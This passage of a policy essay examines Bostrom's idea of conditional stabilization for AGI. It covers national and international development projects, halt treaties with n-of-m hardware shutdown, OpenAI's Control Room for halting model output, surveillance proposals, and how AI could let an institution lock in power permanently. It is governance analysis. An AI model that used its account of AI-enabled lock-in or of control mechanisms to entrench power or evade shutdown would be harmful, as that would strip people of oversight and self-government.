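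If the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, a leader with a margin might have time to restrict a doomsday technology before others could build it. With no margin, many groups would get the technology at the same time. But a leader with a large margin might use it for profit or conquest instead of restricting the technology.

Bostrom recommended "openness for now" and preparation for closer collaboration later. Trusted leading groups would coordinate their research or, ideally, pool it. They would develop the ability to withhold science and algorithms until it was safe to share them, and commit credibly to sharing benefits and influence. A coalition could then have the margin that a single developer would otherwise need. This is an attractive compromise, but outsiders would have to believe that the coalition would keep its promises after it became powerful enough to break them.

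### Three policies

A single dominant state or project would do well on speed. With a large enough lead, it would also have time for safety work, and perhaps the power to stop dangerous projects elsewhere. But it would do badly on continuity. Bostrom (2025) calculates in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that a nationalized American project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's people from ownership and influence, though they would all share the risk. Americans might not have much influence either. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Harry Truman didn't learn of it until President Roosevelt died.

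A national project might not become dominant anyway. The American "Manhattan Project for AI" that some people favor would compete with a similar project in China. If neither pulled far ahead, the two governments would be racing each other, and still no actor would be able to stabilize the world.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, from the research organization Forethought, proposes keeping the monopoly but sharing control of it. It argues that most of the gains come from an international project that has a monopoly on AGI development and makes it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Its preferred model is Intelsat, the international organization that countries set up to run communications satellites. An international project would do better on continuity than a national one, but states would first have to agree to it. Bostrom doubts that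 they would agree soon enough, or that an international organization could run a competitive AGI project.

A treaty could instead prepare for a halt to AI development. States would agree now on which warning signs would trigger the halt, which data centres inspectors could enter, and how to check that everyone had stopped. Development would continue until those signs appeared. This treaty would be conditional in the same sense as conditional stabilization, unlike the 2025 proposal to halt the race to superintelligence immediately.

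Bostrom suggests in passing a mechanism that might be useful here, an "*n*-out-of-*m*" system for remotely disabling critical AI hardware. The hardware would shut down only if at least *n* of *m* keyholders agreed. If five of seven governments had to agree, for example, no government could order a halt alone, but any three could block one. Raising *n* protects against misuse, but it also makes it easier to block a halt that the world needs.

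The treaty does well on continuity because power stays spread among many states. It could also work quickly in an emergency, since states would have done the slow bargaining beforehand. They may find it easier to accept equal rules now, while they don't know who will lead, than after one has pulled ahead.

Its weaknesses are mostly practical. A major power might refuse to join or build a secret facility, and the members might disagree about whether the warning signs had appeared. If better algorithms make powerful AI possible with less hardware, inspectors will have more places to check. A halt could stop a reckless race, but it wouldn't prevent somebody from using a doomsday device whose design was already public.

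Open global investment, the model in Bostrom's 2025 paper, would leave development to one or more companies under government rules. People, funds and governments around the world could buy shares in them. Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo", or more exactly an ideal that the status quo partly resembles, and doesn't propose it with great conviction. He hopes that powerful shareholders in many countries would resist any government's attempt to seize the companies, and that rivals who could invest would be less willing to race.

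Bostrom compares the model with nationalization using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). He estimates a Gini coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership worldwide. For an American project in which all Americans have equal stakes and nobody else has any, it is about 0.96. Ownership under open investment is therefore somewhat less concentrated, but still extremely unequal.

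Control could be more concentrated than profits. Bostrom's illustration includes shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If a company issued a million one-vote shares and 2,000 thousand-vote shares, with equal profits per share, the owners of the thousand-vote shares would receive 0.2 percent of the profits and have two thirds of the votes.

How well open investment serves stabilization depends partly on how many companies are involved. If there are several and one refuses to build a harmful product, another may build it. If there is only one, governments could give it a big lead by subsidizing it and restricting its competitors' access to chips. It would then have more time for safety work, but power would be more concentrated. Bostrom doesn't choose between these versions.

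In both versions, the host government could stop a company from developing more advanced models until it met safety standards, but the American government could use this power only on companies within its reach. Bostrom leaves room for further international agreements, and the model would probably need one, such as a treaty of the kind described above, to satisfy conditional stabilization.

### The cost of delay

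In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when superintelligence should arrive, considering only the interests of people who already exist. He compares developing it to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". In his models, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For many model settings, the best strategy is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

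A simplified example shows why a pause might be worthwhile but short. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7 percent of the world's population. Suppose superintelligence would prevent almost all of these deaths, but has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone. Waiting a year then saves lives on balance only if it reduces that chance by at least about 0.6 percentage points. Safety researchers could probably achieve this at first, when they had a new system to test. Once they had solved the easier problems, another year might no longer reduce the risk by that much.

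The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, considers the paper an argument for AI accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The description fits Bostrom's advice to reach AGI quickly better than it fits the pause before deployment.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't clearly show that Bostrom has changed his earlier position. In the preamble, he says he had also planned to analyze timing from an impersonal perspective, which aims to minimize existential risk, but left this for future work. In the paper's online discussion, a reply that is apparently his says he wouldn't endorse its stance all things considered, though that stance may be one component of a more plausible view. The 2018 paper had already said that people who care a lot about their own survival may want superintelligence to come fast.

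The 2026 argument makes a halt lasting decades harder to justify, at least for people who share its focus on the living. But they would also die in a catastrophic coordination failure, so they still have a reason to want stabilization. A brief pause at the right moment is possible only if developers can pause, preferably together with their rivals, so anyone who accepts Bostrom's advice on timing has a reason to prepare that ability in advance.

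### Arrangements in 2026

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord fits on one page and sets out four layers of checks, including external evaluation and independent board-level oversight.

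*Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the accord creates no legally binding rules, though Trump called it "morally binding". It refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". Outside audits could improve safety and give governments some practice in monitoring AI companies. But all six signatories are American, so the accord can't coordinate a race that includes developers in other countries.

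OpenAI can stop its own models much faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every workload in which the company runs models for research and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The models are also supposed to stop if the system itself goes down. This makes one part of *T* very small, but the 35 seconds don't include the time people take to notice a problem and decide to act. OpenAI also can't use the system to stop a competitor.

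OpenAI has also asked for wider rules. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it called for developers to be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which models learn from rewards. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a later proposal for limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit.

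OpenAI's reason is a coordination problem in which a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. OpenAI says that its pause in training and evaluating its most capable models hurt its competitive position. It wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but hasn't specified the threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass.

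## Objections about liberty and concentrated power

Most critics have written about Bostrom's 2019 article on the vulnerable world hypothesis, or about world government in general, rather than conditional stabilization by name. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* names it, but only as an idea its writer wants to think about more. The criticisms of the article and of world government still matter because conditional stabilization relies on the measures these critics object to. Some apply to all its options and others only to a singleton.

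### A surveillance system on standby

Bostrom illustrates intensive surveillance with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and which objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station" reviews the feed and can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human overseers watch the officers.

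Bostrom thinks such a system may soon be feasible and affordable, though the names sound satirical. He supposes, rather than estimates, a future price of about $140 per person per year, and writes that monitoring the whole world would then take less than 1 percent of world GDP. For 7.6 billion people, the total would be about $1.06 trillion a year, which was 0.8 percent of world GDP in 2017 after adjusting for purchasing power, or 1.3 percent at market exchange rates. In either case, money probably wouldn't be the main obstacle.

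A system like this could be dangerous even if nobody switched it on. Bostrom quotes a warning by the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in homes that the police activated only with a warrant. The police might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and would give enormous power to anyone who later wanted to misuse them. Bostrom calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism" and agrees that building it is a risk even if nobody intends to use it.

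A simple inequality makes the trade-off explicit. Preparation pays if

*p* · *s* · *L* > *m* · *T* + *c*

where

- *p* is the chance that the world will need drastic stabilization;
- *s* is how much preparation raises the chance of a rescue if the need arises;
- *L* is the loss that a rescue would avert;
- *m* is how much preparation raises the chance of tyranny;
- *T* is the cost of that tyranny;
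- *c* is the cost of building and maintaining the system.

Suppose, to invent some numbers, that *p* is 2 percent, *s* is 50 percent, *c* is zero, and tyranny would be as bad as the catastrophe, so *T* = *L*. The left side is then 1 percent of *L*, and preparation stops being worthwhile once it adds more than one percentage point to the chance of tyranny. If tyranny would be twice as bad, the threshold is half a point. Nobody can estimate *m* that precisely, so the inequality doesn't give a clear answer when the chance of an emergency is low.

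Bostrom has two replies, which both amount to saying that *m* could be small. The first is "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information they legitimately needed, with names and faces removed where possible. Bostrom leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this. The safeguard works only while the parties stay independent, and a government that could arrest or replace them might get all the permissions it wanted. Collecting permissions also takes time, which is a problem for a system meant to respond within hours or days.

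His second reply is that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a crisis. He expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A government building a surveillance system then would probably spend little time on privacy protections. If the careful project prevents this, *m* could even be negative.

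But this comparison matters only if a crisis comes, or if governments would have built something similar anyway. With the invented numbers, no emergency comes in 98 percent of cases, and in many of those the careful project may be the only one anyone builds. Bostrom does think societies might drift towards near-total surveillance without any shock, because it is convenient. If so, a well-designed system may be safer than the one they would otherwise get.

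The objection applies fully to conditional stabilization if that means building such a system in advance. It applies much less to a standby treaty for halting AI development, since inspecting data centres doesn't require watching people at home.

### Emergency powers that never end

The desideratum gives a condition for starting stabilization but none for ending it. This omission is especially worrying in the case of a singleton, which by definition can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, including a popular movement to abolish it.

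In Bostrom's account, a period of vulnerability ends when, for example, people develop an affordable defence against the dangerous technology. The emergency measures could then lapse. But some weapons may have no good defence, in which case the world would stay vulnerable and the measures would have to be permanent. Even when the danger passes, the people running the singleton may be reluctant to admit it.

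The economist Bryan Caplan explains why a bad world government might be very hard to remove in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom and Ćirković edited. Totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones didn't last very long. Caplan thinks this was partly luck. Nazi Germany fell only because it lost a war. The Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

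According to Caplan, party officials lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A totalitarian state can try to prevent this by cutting itself off, but then it stops learning from other countries and falls behind until they are strong enough to overthrow it. A totalitarian world state would face neither problem, because its officials would have no freer country to compare it with and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone.

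Caplan guesses that there is a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. His estimate is 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries doesn't decrease, and 25 percent if it decreases to one. By his figures, a single world government therefore raises the risk by about 25 percentage points compared with a world that keeps all its countries. If *T* = *L* and *c* = 0 in the inequality above, creating such a government in advance would be worthwhile only if *p* · *s* were at least about 25 percent.

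Caplan doesn't claim these numbers are very precise, and he isn't especially alarmed by them. In a 2008 Econlib post, he told readers that if the chapter made them afraid for their own future, they were taking him too seriously.

His argument counts more against a singleton than against surveillance. He doubts that better surveillance would make totalitarian regimes last longer, because jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was already enough to keep a country afraid, and the real threat to these regimes came from secret sceptics inside the party. But he seems to underestimate the danger of the High-tech Panopticon, which could also record what party officials said in private.

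AI could also remove the need for human officials and successors. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence would make it feasible for an institution to pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They go through the ways in which governments have fallen and explain how AI could block each of them:

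- AI systems wouldn't age, and copies in many places would protect them from accidents and assassination, so there would be no problem of succession.
- AI systems could do the work of soldiers and police, so the regime wouldn't depend on people who might join a coup.
- If some of the systems' values drifted, the institution could start a fresh copy with the original values and ask it to judge difficult cases.
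- An institution with uncontested economic and military dominance could cheaply watch everyone else for weapons of mass destruction, for rival institutions, and for attempts to leave for space.

They argue that permanent stability is feasible, not that it is likely, and they assume that people will learn to make AI systems reliably follow the intended values. But they point out that a dominant actor wouldn't have to establish permanent stability at the start. It could first make itself secure for a few decades, then for a few centuries, and so on. An emergency government might therefore become permanent even if nobody planned it.

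One reply is that a singleton can be democratic. Bostrom suggested to Caplan in correspondence that a democratic world government might guard against a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan answered that any world government would probably begin democratically, but he worries that it might later stop being democratic, when no free countries would be left outside it.

*AGI and Lock-in* gives Bostrom's side some support by arguing that the technology that could preserve a tyranny could also protect basic rights, or allow an institution to change only through a few approved means, such as democratic voting. Some stability may even be necessary to rule out a permanent tyranny. This answers Caplan if the founders get the design right, but they would have to do so during an emergency, with little chance of correcting a serious mistake.

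Another reply is that the singleton's powers could be narrow. Bostrom emphasizes that his argument supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes and to solve coordination problems that would otherwise devastate civilization. The argument doesn't require a world government that sets taxes or school curricula. But an authority strong enough to stop any country from building a forbidden weapon would probably be strong enough to do other things too. Citizens would need courts, elections or rival centres of power to keep it within its limits, but a singleton by definition can overcome threats from any rivals.

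### Who decides

In the 2018 paper, the option to stabilize the world may belong to "some actor or actors". The wording doesn't specify who decides whether the condition is met, or whether anyone else has to agree.

Bostrom acknowledges in the 2019 article that, as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis is concerned, it would theoretically be satisfactory if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a stabilization scheme on everyone else in a dire emergency. Stabilization need not, for this purpose, be achievable by fully legitimate means. He adds that legitimacy may be attractive for other reasons, but those reasons have to come from outside the argument.

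Bostrom and colleagues discuss legitimacy elsewhere in the 2018 paper, where they list consent, participation and accountability among the principles that advanced AI could undermine. One of their examples is a "super-persuader", an AI system that could talk almost any person or group into almost anything. They suggest that consent might then count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser. In an emergency, a government with such a system could persuade the public that the condition was met whether or not it was, so a vote in favor of drastic measures wouldn't prove very much.

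Even sincere leaders might judge wrongly. Caplan fears that "overblown doomsday worries" will become the justification for world government. He thinks history shows that people underrate moderation and inaction. Many countries that "did nothing" about poverty in the twentieth century became rich through gradual growth, while many that waged total war on it ended up with starvation. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that drastic interventions based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a more ordinary technology.

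Neither argument contradicts the desideratum as written. Caplan grants that a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is doomed without decisive action, but he doubts the people who say such an emergency has arrived.

False alarms become more likely as the number of possible actors grows. In a note to the 2019 article, Bostrom describes the "unilateralist's curse", in which many people with the same goals can each act alone, and one of them will probably misjudge the evidence and act even when doing so is unwise. His example is scientists who might publish a dangerous secret, and the problem applies equally to governments that might impose drastic measures.

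Suppose, as an invented example, that five governments can each trigger stabilization, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly believing the condition is met. If their mistakes are independent, there is about a 23 percent chance of at least one false alarm. If any three of the five must agree, this falls to about 0.1 percent. But if the danger is real and each government has a 70 percent chance of recognizing it, at least one will almost certainly do so, while three or more will do so only about 84 percent of the time. Requiring agreement therefore prevents nearly all the false alarms but leaves about one real emergency in six without a response.

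Governments that rely on the same intelligence reports will tend to make the same mistakes, so requiring several of them to agree would give weaker protection against false alarms in practice. Still, such a rule seems much better than leaving the decision to whoever is strong enough to make it. The desideratum is compatible with this rule but doesn't require it.

Some critics worry more broadly about who gains power from talk of existential danger. Hobson and Corry ask in the title of a 2023 article whether "existential security" means safeguarding humanity or globalizing power. Ćirković thinks they have partly misunderstood Bostrom, and says Bostrom's proposals increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the threat. This defence depends on whoever decides having judged the threat correctly, because if they have exaggerated it, the measures will be excessive by the same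 amount.

### Catastrophes that control could cause

Ćirković himself warns that repression could produce more of the people it is meant to stop. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect" after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye, an astrophysics graduate, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution. She comes to despise humankind and later answers a message from an alien civilization by inviting it to invade the Earth.

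In the vicious circle Ćirković describes, more surveillance and policing gradually lead to totalitarianism, which radicalizes more people. This makes the world more vulnerable and seems to justify still more surveillance. He recommends reducing the influence of totalitarian movements and trying to deradicalize people who might want to destroy civilization.

A novel is weak evidence for how common this is, although Ćirković also cites scholars who have studied the nihilism of totalitarian movements. Ye's main collaborator in the novel, an American billionaire, turns against humanity because of a radical environmental ideology, not repression. The effect may also be modest. Halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce the risk only slightly, and doubling it might raise the risk by only about 6 percentage points. Surveillance that stopped most attacks could easily offset that increase,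 but oppressive and ineffective surveillance would leave the world worse off.

Centralized power also makes some disasters harder to notice. Caplan points out that people in totalitarian countries are afraid to report bad news, because warning of a disaster can look like disloyalty. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Mao's Great Leap Forward caused a famine that killed 30 million people. But Caplan says these regimes can be very effective once they take a problem seriously, as when Stalin made nuclear weapons the Soviet economy's overriding priority. A repressive world authority might therefore miss new dangers even if it responded well to the one it was created to address.

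Bostrom recognizes a similar danger, calling a world government a possible "single point of failure". A world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live. He also notes that surveillance within countries could make war between them worse. The bloodiest wars have depended on states that could tax, conscript and indoctrinate their people effectively. Unless relations between states also improve, domestic surveillance could thus increase the danger of the kind of coordination failure it can't prevent.

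In a comment on Maxwell Tabarrok's post *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, someone who appears to be Tabarrok doubts that mass surveillance would help even if a single malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions. The commenter argues that a government would have to use the surveillance to stop the pandemic and then not do more harm with it afterwards, and thinks neither is very likely under any familiar form of government. The commenter suggests that very good vaccines, protective equipment or genetic improvements to the immune system could be enough. Another commenter replies that the post exaggerates what Bostrom recommends.

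Conditional stabilization applies only when milder measures would fail, so the point about vaccines doesn't count against it. The doubt about governments is more serious, because the desideratum depends on the assumption that some set of drastic measures would avert the catastrophe. If no government could be trusted with such measures, the world might face an emergency in which every available response was as bad as the catastrophe itself.

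### Liberty as a limit

The vector field method is supposed to give people with different values a common reason to change course. Bostrom suggests that even people who are highly suspicious of government surveillance would presumably favor much more of it if it were necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. This is plausible for people who weigh liberty against safety, because a large enough danger will outweigh any finite loss of liberty.

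Other people treat liberty as a limit on what anyone may do. They first rule out the options that violate people's rights, and then choose the best of those that remain. Let *S*(*a*) be how safe an action *a* makes the world, and *F*(*a*) how much freedom it leaves. Someone who weighs the two chooses, from all possible actions, the one with the highest value of

*w* · *S*(*a*) + *F*(*a*)

Someone who weighs liberty against safety may eventually choose the High-tech Panopticon if superintelligence is a reason to give safety more weight. But a person who treats liberty as a limit considers only permissible actions, so if the Panopticon isn't one of them, no increase in the weight on safety will make them choose it.

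Bostrom mentions that a frightened government might lock up anyone who seemed, according to unreliable indicators, to have more than a 1 percent chance of trying to destroy a city. If the chance were exactly 1 percent for each prisoner, 99 out of every 100 would be innocent. Someone who weighs harms against benefits would readily accept 99 unjust imprisonments to save a million people, but someone who believes it is always wrong to imprison the innocent would refuse even to save ten million.

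Few people think every right is absolute, and many who treat rights as limits also think a terrible enough danger can override them. Even Michael Huemer (2020), a philosopher who otherwise defends anarchism, sets out an argument of this kind in *The Case for Tyranny*. The argument is that technology that is more useful for good purposes is usually more useful for bad ones too, just as a knife that cuts broccoli easily also cuts flesh. On this argument, if technology keeps improving for long enough, a single person will be able to destroy everything cheaply and easily.

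But allowing exceptions to rights in an emergency doesn't justify building the whole system beforehand. If rights may be overridden only when catastrophe is otherwise nearly certain, a 2 percent chance of someday needing the Panopticon isn't a reason to make everyone wear a tag now. Someone with this view could accept the conditional aim and still reject the standby capacity, even after learning that improvised measures would come too late.

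International law contains limits of this kind in *jus cogens*, the norms that no state may set aside, which include the prohibitions of slavery, torture and genocide. Bostrom and colleagues cite these norms in a footnote as evidence of wide agreement that individuals should have substantial rights, but don't consider whether the norms should limit conditional stabilization. Adding that limit would make the desideratum acceptable to more people, but it wouldn't protect privacy or free speech, which governments may restrict in emergencies.

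Consent would remove more of the disagreement, since states can agree to let inspectors into their laboratories and data centres. People who treat liberty as a limit can also usually support defensive force against someone building a doomsday weapon. The hardest case is a country that refuses to monitor its citizens because its constitution protects their privacy. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, and thinks other countries would have good grounds for complaint. Someone who treats liberty as a limit may agree that those countries could complain, negotiate or impose sanctions, but not that they could force monitoring on people who had done nothing wrong.
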